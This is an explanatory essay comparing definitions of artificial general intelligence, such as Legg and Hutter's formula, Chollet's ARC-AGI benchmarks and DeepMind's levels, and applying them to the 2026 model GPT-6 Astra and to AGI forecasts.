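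Dolgikh suggests checking whether a system still succeeds when the wording of a problem changes slightly. He gave a GPT model an unpunctuated puzzle about whether "bax" is less than "jax", and it could not make sense of the question. He calls this a quick experiment with no statistical weight, and it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. But the method is useful, and Hendrycks and colleagues similarly advise testers to rephrase questions or use new ones of the same kind, in case a developer has trained its model on the originals. They also usually treat a high score on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for having the ability it tests.

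In reply to the broader objection, Burnell and colleagues say that their framework is about what a system can accomplish, however it does so. They recommend testing each faculty with several kinds of task, so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one format, and reporting the uncertainty in every score. Their reply is a good answer if the claim is only that an AI performs as well as people on a wide range of new tasks. It is less convincing when someone uses a short test to predict how an AI will do at work it hasn't been tested on, because psychologists have established the link between test scores and such work only in humans. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how scores for each faculty relate to real-world performance, and they want each system tested on the work it will do before anyone deploys it.

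The two frameworks could also disagree about the same product. For example, an AI might write notes to a file during one session and reread them two days later. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools when they test long-term memory storage, so the AI would probably fail. Burnell and colleagues, who prefer to test whole systems, would judge its memory by how well it keeps track of information, so it could pass if its notes were good enough.

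## AGI defined by the ability to learn new tasks

Definitions based on paid work or cognitive tests mostly count the skills a system already has. Some researchers think this measures the wrong thing, because developers can give a machine almost any single skill by programming it in or training on enough examples. In their view, intelligence is the ability to acquire skills. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but could never learn draughts therefore has very little intelligence, and a less skilled child who learns draughts in an afternoon has more.

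### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the title of Goertzel's book, later worked with the AI researcher Marcus Hutter on a formula for intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to anything that acts, including people, flies and computer programs.

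In their setup, a system chooses an action, the environment responds with an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the system guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins the coins if it is right. One head is the best guess for fair coins. If the coins are biased, a system that learns will notice and change its guess. The formula for a system's intelligence is:

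Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the system, *μ* is an environment, and *V* is the total reward the system can expect to earn there, which is at most 1. *K* is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A system's intelligence is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in all environments that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights because they consider it intelligent to follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

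Suppose there were only two environments, a guessing game with a 3-bit description and chess with a 10-bit description. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A chess specialist that earns 0 in the guessing game and 1 in chess scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A simple learner that earns 0.5 in the guessing game and 0.1 in chess scores about 0.063, about 64 times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

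Nobody can calculate these scores exactly for real environments. To prove that a program is the shortest description of chess, someone would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those may run forever, and there is no general method for telling which ones will stop. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning a calculation can approach the answer without reaching it. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a practical test. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passed a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

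The scores also depend on which programming language the descriptions use. In a language with chess built in as a command, chess might take 3 bits and the guessing game 10. The specialist would then score 0.125 and the learner 0.013. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, and they expect that number to be small for reasonable languages. But the seven bits in this example change each weight by a factor of 128, enough to reverse the ranking.

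Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this problem is general. An unfavourable choice of language gives the theoretical system that is supposed to have the highest possible score close to the lowest, while a suitable choice gives any strategy that a computer can follow close to the highest. Their proof puts a large weight on an environment that gives no further reward to any system that departs from a chosen strategy. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" unless someone can justify a particular language. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), considers allowing only languages that are easy to translate to and from a reference language, but then someone has to choose the reference language.

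Some critics also reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

### Chollet's definition

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that no single scale can cover every kind of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he compares intelligence with physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at many sports, but no human body can cope with the surface of Venus. Human thinking is specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule. He therefore argues that researchers must choose a range of tasks before measuring intelligence, and that for now they can sensibly assess only the range that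 matters to humans.

Within that range, Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Simplified, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

"Value" is how much people care about a task. "Difficulty" is how far a solution for new cases must differ from the simplest solution for the training cases. For example, suppose a system has to label points on a line as true or false, and learns in training that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but this fails if −0.1 is also true. If the simplest rule worked on every new point, the task would have zero difficulty, and solving it would show no intelligence.

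Suppose two systems both reach a score of 90% on the same task, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000. If neither started with any relevant knowledge and every example contained the same amount of new information, the first system would be 1,000 times as intelligent on this task. But if the first system's developer had built in as much relevant knowledge as 9,990 examples contain, the denominators would be equal and the advantage would disappear. Legg and Hutter's formula has no such correction, so a system gets full credit for knowledge that its developer supplied.

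Chollet's formula is no easier to calculate, because it also measures information by the length of the shortest possible programs. He offers it as a guide for designing tests and does not claim that it is the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

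Efficient learning may also matter less for software than for people. A system that needs 10,000 examples to learn bookkeeping needs them only once, because its owner can then copy it into every office. Needing that many examples is a problem when nobody has them, as with a new disease or one firm's unusual accounts.

### The three ARC-AGI benchmarks

Chollet turned his definition into a series of tests, now called ARC-AGI, which the ARC Prize Foundation runs. In ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles avoid language and school knowledge and require only what Chollet believes people are born with, such as a basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and shapes. He wanted to test whether a system could learn a rule from very few examples when its developers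 did not know the rule in advance.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024. A contest that year offered $600,000 for exceeding 85%, but the highest score was 55.5%. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but used puzzles that combine several rules, to test whether systems could combine simple ideas. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3.0% on it in May 2025. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% in September, according to results OpenAI published at Astra's launch.

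ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, was the first major change of format. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes the first two versions as tests of static reasoning and the third as a test of interactive reasoning. The test-taker plays short, turn-based games without instructions and must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve every game.

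ARC-AGI-3 scores each level by dividing the number of actions a human takes by the number the AI takes, then squaring the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Using fewer actions than the human earns nothing extra. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human standard is the second-best of ten first-time players. The percentages are not comparable with those on earlier versions of the test, because those count solved puzzles.

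The best score at release was 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised figures. Some later scores appear below, including results for the intermediate models that Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Model | ARC Prize's standard test | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
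| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

### The dispute over the harness

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses (the software around the model). With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next. It also replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary (compaction).

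OpenAI had raised the issue before Astra's launch. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official test had discarded that model's reasoning after every action. It was also unclear whether the test had given Claude models features that OpenAI's models lacked. If it had, even the standard scores would be an imperfect comparison.

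The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggest that memory was Astra's main difficulty. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including no extended reasoning. On the games it solved both ways, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter.

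Astra's score depends on what counts as part of the system. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also treats every company's model the same way. But human players can remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage. Burnell and colleagues, who recommend testing whole products, would presumably prefer the adapter score if customers can use the same features.

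Some harnesses supply much more than memory. The Decoder reports that a hand-built harness for one ARC-AGI-3 game raised Opus 4.6's score on that game to 97.1%, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. In another setup, Astra could write and run code, and it wrote its own programs to plan routes and predict guards' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no such help.

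Chollet's definition suggests that a harness containing knowledge of the game should reduce the credit for solving it, because the harness adds to the system's prior knowledge. General memory features contain nothing about the game. Chollet has taken roughly this position, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that any customer can use, provided testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. Models still have to be compared on the same kind of score, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The matching figure for Astra was 62.7%.

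### What the rapid gains mean

One explanation for the gains is that models have become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger reasoning, which let it explore and plan with less guidance. ARC Prize also found that Astra recorded the positions of objects, the rules and the plan in its own compact notation. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. Once the leading models had worked out a game's rules, they usually played about as efficiently as humans, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game.

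Another explanation is that developers have trained models on this kind of game. Opus 5 was the first leading model Anthropic developed after the format became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the company has not explained the gain. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics, stating the hidden rules before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

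Contest results also suggest, if the reported figures are right, that a system can do well on the ARC-AGI puzzles without being much use for anything else. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entries, which teams build for the contest, scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

The two explanations are compatible. The official games are not public, so models cannot have memorised published solutions, and Astra must have worked out at least some new rules during play. But ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a model takes during the test, whereas Chollet's definition also takes into account what it learned beforehand. A model that had practised on a million similar games might solve a new one in very few moves, and most of its apparent efficiency would come from prior knowledge. Nobody outside the companies can check how much practice the models had. The results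 are good evidence that models now learn new games of this kind quickly, but much weaker evidence about how quickly they learn other things.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many problems outside the test. This makes the benchmark more useful for ruling AGI out than for confirming it. When ordinary people could solve every game and the best AI scored below 1%, there was clearly something people could learn that AI could not. Astra's success removes that objection to calling it AGI, but there may be others.

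### Whether generality depends on the choice of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a more formal version of Chollet's claim that intelligence needs a stated range of tasks. It argues that a system can be AGI only relative to a distribution of tasks, meaning a set of possible tasks with a probability for each. Under the paper's definition, a system must meet nine conditions within limits on time and computing power. The conditions include breadth, adapting to new tasks and knowing how likely the system is to succeed.

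The basic proof takes a system that does one task well and another badly. The system can qualify as AGI if the task distribution contains only the first task, but not if it contains only the second. The conclusion is correct, but the proof relies on distributions that nobody would use to test generality. The same argument would show that there are no good drivers, because a driver who copes with every ordinary road might fail on an icy mountain pass. People can agree on who drives well because they have similar roads in mind.

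Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can cost a system its AGI status, but the proof does not show this. Suppose the breadth condition lets a system fail 5% of tasks, and a particular system fails 1%. It will still meet the condition unless more than 4% of the probability moves to tasks it fails. Only a system already close to the limit would be vulnerable to a very small change. A theorem about robustness has a similar flaw. Under this theorem, a system is not robust if some disturbance harms its performance on any nonzero share of tasks, but this follows only if the condition tolerates no failures.

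Majumdar also concludes that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. This relies on Rice's theorem, that no program can decide such questions about the behaviour of all other programs. It is doubtful that the theorem applies, because it concerns programs that may run for ever. Majumdar's systems have limited time, so a tester with a finite list of tasks could in principle run a system on all of them. Even if the theorem does apply, testers can still estimate how well a particular system performs by giving it a sample of tasks.

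It is still reasonable to ask anyone who calls a system AGI which tasks they have in mind. Majumdar's objection that AGI timelines are a "category error" applies only to forecasts that leave the tasks unspecified. It does not apply to Khoja's forecast of a 95% score on the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is clear enough to turn out true or false.

Tasks have to be chosen, but some choices are better than others. A system that quickly learned ARC-AGI-3's games, Witness's puzzles and an unfamiliar office job would have a much better claim to generality than one that had learned only the games.

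## How verdicts and forecasts change with the definition

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that when reporters pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived". ARC Prize, which had just measured Astra's record scores on its game benchmark, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

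### Claims made without a test

Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Brockman had agreed that the definition of AGI was still unsettled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. OpenAI's official account did not use the term, according to The Next Web (2026).

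Huang was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's data centre campus in Abilene, and OpenAI trained Astra there on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Both men therefore had a commercial interest in saying that AGI had arrived, which is a reason to want evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026).

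Brockman then shared Huang's post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". That claim is too vague for Astra's results to confirm or refute. But the results give some support to the idea that Astra is not a special dividing line, since it scored 61 on a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

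Huang had made a similar claim in March 2026, but that time he was responding to a specific definition. In *“We've achieved AGI,” says Nvidia CEO*, Jacobs (2026) recounts that the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang said, but he pointed out that Fridman had not said the company must last. He imagined an agent creating an app that became hugely popular for a couple of months. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". His answer was yes only if the company did not have to last, and even his example of a brief success was hypothetical.

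A government can also change the label without changing what it refers to. According to a column in Infobae, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to use "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Until Congress adopts a new definition, the new term covers whatever "artificial intelligence" covers in existing law. This includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, which would probably include a spam filter.

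### What testers have measured

The AGI Society published its comparison on 10 September, a week after the launch. It compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and said that none of these tests was generally accepted. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the society sorted the evidence into results from Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable evidence. It concluded that the published evidence did not yet show that Astra was AGI. This is weaker than saying that Astra is not AGI, because a model may have an ability that nobody has tested.

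The direct results vary widely. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. It reported 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of professional tasks in real software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can complete business workflows across several applications.

These percentages are not directly comparable. A score of 41.4% on AutomationBench would be superhuman if skilled people scored 30%, but poor if they scored 95%. The spread still shows how much a verdict can depend on the choice of benchmark. Judged only by FrontierMath, the model would seem to have almost nothing left to learn, but someone using it to automate an office would see it fail more often than it succeeded. The lowest score was also improving quickly, since GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 18.1% on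 AutomationBench.

For two of the older tests, Alan Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society relied on results from earlier GPT models. In the imitation game, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. The earlier results are reasonable evidence about Astra's conversation, although developers can make a newer model sound less human on purpose. In the Lovelace Test, a machine must produce something that its designers cannot explain from its design. This may be too easy for language models, because their developers can seldom explain in detail why a model produced a particular sentence.

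Other proposals require a body. In Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Astra has no body, but researchers have connected it to robots, with mixed results. It briefly had the highest average on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. It did very well on tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. A couple more tasks requiring precise movements might have kept it out of first place.

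A harder test followed in November, when Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0. None of the nine got a single item of laundry into a washing machine, so they seem far from being able to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. But some of the difficulty may come from the software that connects the model to the robot. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts, and in all ten with better controls.

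The AGI Society also declined to credit Astra with another system's work. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and check it. Anyone who requires one system to meet a definition by itself cannot combine the two models' achievements.

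Tech Trenches noticed that the launch materials did not include GDPval, an OpenAI test close to the wording of the company's charter. It is a blind comparison between a model and experienced professionals on assignments from 44 occupations. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking had won or tied in 70.9% of comparisons. On a generous reading, a model released nine months before Astra therefore already matched professionals at most of the tasks. But a tie falls short of the charter's "outperform", and the assignments are complete and well specified, unlike much of an actual job.

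### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

In his reply to Huang, Marcus referred to a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. Their piece, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

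They expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks:

- follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two tasks require an expert's ability: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-programmer. The last four, which are at the limits of the most proficient humans, are writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making Nobel-quality discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify.

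Developers may spend up to roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work tailoring a system to each task, but they may not use ten completely separate systems. A panel of judges will decide the bet. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, partly so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware.

Hardly any human could meet the threshold of eight. An AI that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would have six points, and translating proofs would bring it to seven. To reach eight, it would still have to produce a prize-quality book, screenplay or discovery. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, an analysis by the consultancy Forrester, objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and accuses critics of moving the goalposts.

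The objection is fair if people treat the list as a minimum standard for AGI. But Marcus and Brundage wrote only that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality, which leaves open whether a system with fewer could be general. The list is therefore better for confirming AGI than for ruling it out, and Marcus went beyond the terms of the bet when he used it against Huang.

Marcus's assessment of Astra changed within days. In comments quoted in the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. After Huang's post, he said Astra met one or two, according to Business Today. The judges don't have to rule on all ten until after 2027.

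### One model under twelve definitions

Forrester judged Astra to be an early, "competent" form of AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. Its analysts admitted that the learning lasts only one session and that collaboration remains unreliable, so their category allows for close human supervision. The AI researcher Joscha Bach is much stricter. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact and would not need to read the whole internet.

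The table applies definitions from the research literature, companies and commentators to Astra.

| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broad ability, even if weak (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes | Earlier language models already qualified |
| Competent under close supervision (Forrester) | Yes | It learns within a session and builds its own tools |
| Equals most experts at most computer tasks (Mollick) | Unclear | It is strong in many fields, but nobody has compared it with experts across the full range |
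| Outperforms humans at most valuable work, with high autonomy (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown | No published test covers most paid work |
| Does nearly all non-physical work at expert level (METR) | Probably not | It fails most of the business workflows in AutomationBench |
| Usable in almost any industrial or military operation (Gubrud) | Probably not | It is unreliable at physical tasks |
| Produces 10% growth in world GDP | No | World growth is far lower |
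| Scores 100% in ten cognitive domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Probably not | Its learning does not last beyond a session |
| Does not lag behind humans in any faculty (Burnell and colleagues) | Not tested | Nobody has published a full profile |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No verdict | The formula has no pass mark, and nobody can calculate it exactly |
| Learns any human skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Not shown | It learned one kind of game efficiently |
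| Does eight of ten set tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not so far | Marcus credits it with one or two |

More testing could change several of these verdicts, but not the first, which depends only on how little someone is willing to require. A full cognitive profile or a blind comparison with professionals would replace "not tested" or "not shown" with a result, so part of the dispute about Astra comes from a lack of evidence. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in Information Age, doubts that one test could ever be enough, because the "G" in AGI stands for "general".

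The verdicts differ most on autonomy. The Infobae column distinguishes an AI that does well-specified tasks under supervision from one that people can leave to work alone. It calls the first description defensible for current models, but says they still lack the long-term memory, continual learning and reliability on long, open-ended tasks needed for the second. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* argues that Astra goes further towards autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. On OSWorld 2.0, for example, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor.

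The required reliability matters as much as the task. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is enough. At an 80% success rate, the figure falls to 70 minutes. An employer who checks every result might accept 50%, but one who leaves an agent alone overnight would want a rate above 80%.

### How forecasts depend on the target

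Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also depend on the definition. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first target combines a text-based Turing test with a test of common-sense language, a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. The second has a longer and harder Turing test, questions from many academic subjects and difficult programming problems, and requires the system to be able to assemble a model car.

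*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) set a higher standard, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median date was 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%, so their unconditional median would be later than 2050.

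| Who made the forecast | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, 2026 | A set of language, mathematics and game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Harder tests, plus assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | Beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Same as above | 2050, if before 2100 |
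| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The last two rows come from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023. They are now of historical interest, since the respondents had not seen the agents of 2026. The forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, yet machines that could do every task, including coordinating the other tasks, could presumably do every occupation immediately or soon afterwards.

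Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to deployment, but survey respondents were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption for both targets. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the order and wording of the questions. Respondents considered several specific occupations before the question about all occupations, which may have made them think of jobs that are hard to automate. "Every task" is more abstract, and it is easier to imagine a machine doing it.

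### Disagreement about definitions and about progress

Nobody has measured how much of the disagreement over dates comes from definitions, but some comparisons hold one factor roughly constant. Metaculus users as a group put the harder target about four years after the easier one. Sarma and colleagues report that different wording can move estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey is larger, but it reflects unstable answers more than the time between the two events.

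Changes in beliefs about progress can move forecast dates as much as changes in the definition. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for machines doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047 with no change in the target. The forecast for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues also found that people still disagree substantially when they use the same definition and information, even if they have similar training and work in the same organisation.

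The 18-year gap between the forecast for the harder Metaculus target and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert median can't be cleanly divided between the effect of the definitions and the effect of who was asked. The Institute's definition requires far more professional skill but leaves out mainly physical jobs, while Metaculus requires a robot that can build a model car. The two groups of forecasters also differ. A survey that asked the same people to date several precisely worded targets would separate these effects better, especially if it varied the order of the questions.

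Some public disagreements about when AGI will arrive seem to be mostly about what the term means. The Hans India's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* reports Huang's claim that AGI is here now alongside an estimate of five to eight years from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Hassabis said that current models lacked continual learning and long-term planning. Huang might well have agreed, since he gave agents no chance of building a company like Nvidia.

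## Schemes that divide AI development into levels

Some researchers and companies describe AI progress with several levels instead of a single threshold. This makes it easier to discuss a system like Astra, which some people call AGI and others do not. The levels can be a classification, which sorts systems by what they can do, or a sequence, in which development also has to reach one level before the next. Exam grades are a classification, because a student can get an A without ever having got a C. School, university and a doctorate, by contrast, are a sequence, because universities rarely admit people who have not finished school. Calling AGI the next stage of AI development assumes that the levels are a sequence.

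### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

In 2023 Morris and colleagues proposed classifying AI systems by performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks it can do. They hoped the scheme would make discussion of AI clearer, as the standard levels of driving automation had done for self-driving cars.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
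|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Online marketplaces where people do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
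| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (superintelligence) |

The percentiles cover only people who have the relevant skill. If one adult in ten can play chess and a program beats half of those players, it outperforms 95% of all adults but is rated only Competent.

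A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI" overall.

Under this scheme, a kind of AGI already existed in 2023. However, Morris and colleagues say Competent AGI most closely matches most earlier ideas of AGI. They place Agüera y Arcas's broader view at Emerging and OpenAI's charter definition at Exceptional. The charter's placement is surprising because, by some readings of "humans", a system at the 50th percentile of skilled workers would already be close to outperforming humans at most work.

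Morris and colleagues do not settle how many tasks a system must do well to reach a level. They require the level's performance on "most" tasks, but they also expect the eventual pass mark to be a very high percentage of some benchmark. A system that was Competent at 60% of tasks would meet the first standard but not the second. They did not build the benchmark, so their ratings of systems are estimates, and some break the scheme's own rules. For example, they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, but the Expert level requires a comparison with people who are skilled at drawing, which is a much higher standard.

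The scheme has only two values for generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to this and propose five levels of generality based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. Their levels would help classify a system that could do twenty kinds of office work and nothing else, since such a system does not fit well in either category.

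Nobody can say with confidence which level Astra has reached. The GDPval results for an earlier OpenAI model suggest that Astra is Competent at many tasks, but its level depends on how heavily a future benchmark weights Astra's failures at office workflows and its lack of lasting learning.

The performance levels have an order by definition, since any system at the 90th percentile is also above the 50th. But developers do not have to build a Competent system before an Expert one, because a new system can enter the table at any level. Systems also do not have to move from the narrow column to the general one. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached level 5 without becoming general, while ChatGPT entered the general column at level 1. Burnell and colleagues nevertheless later described the levels as "important stages on the path toward general intelligence", which makes the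 classification sound like a sequence.

### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues keep autonomy apart from ability. Their second scale describes how people and AI divide the work:

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task, and AI does minor parts | Checking grammar |
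| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and an AI work as equals | Training with a chess program |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the task | Using AI for research on protein folding |
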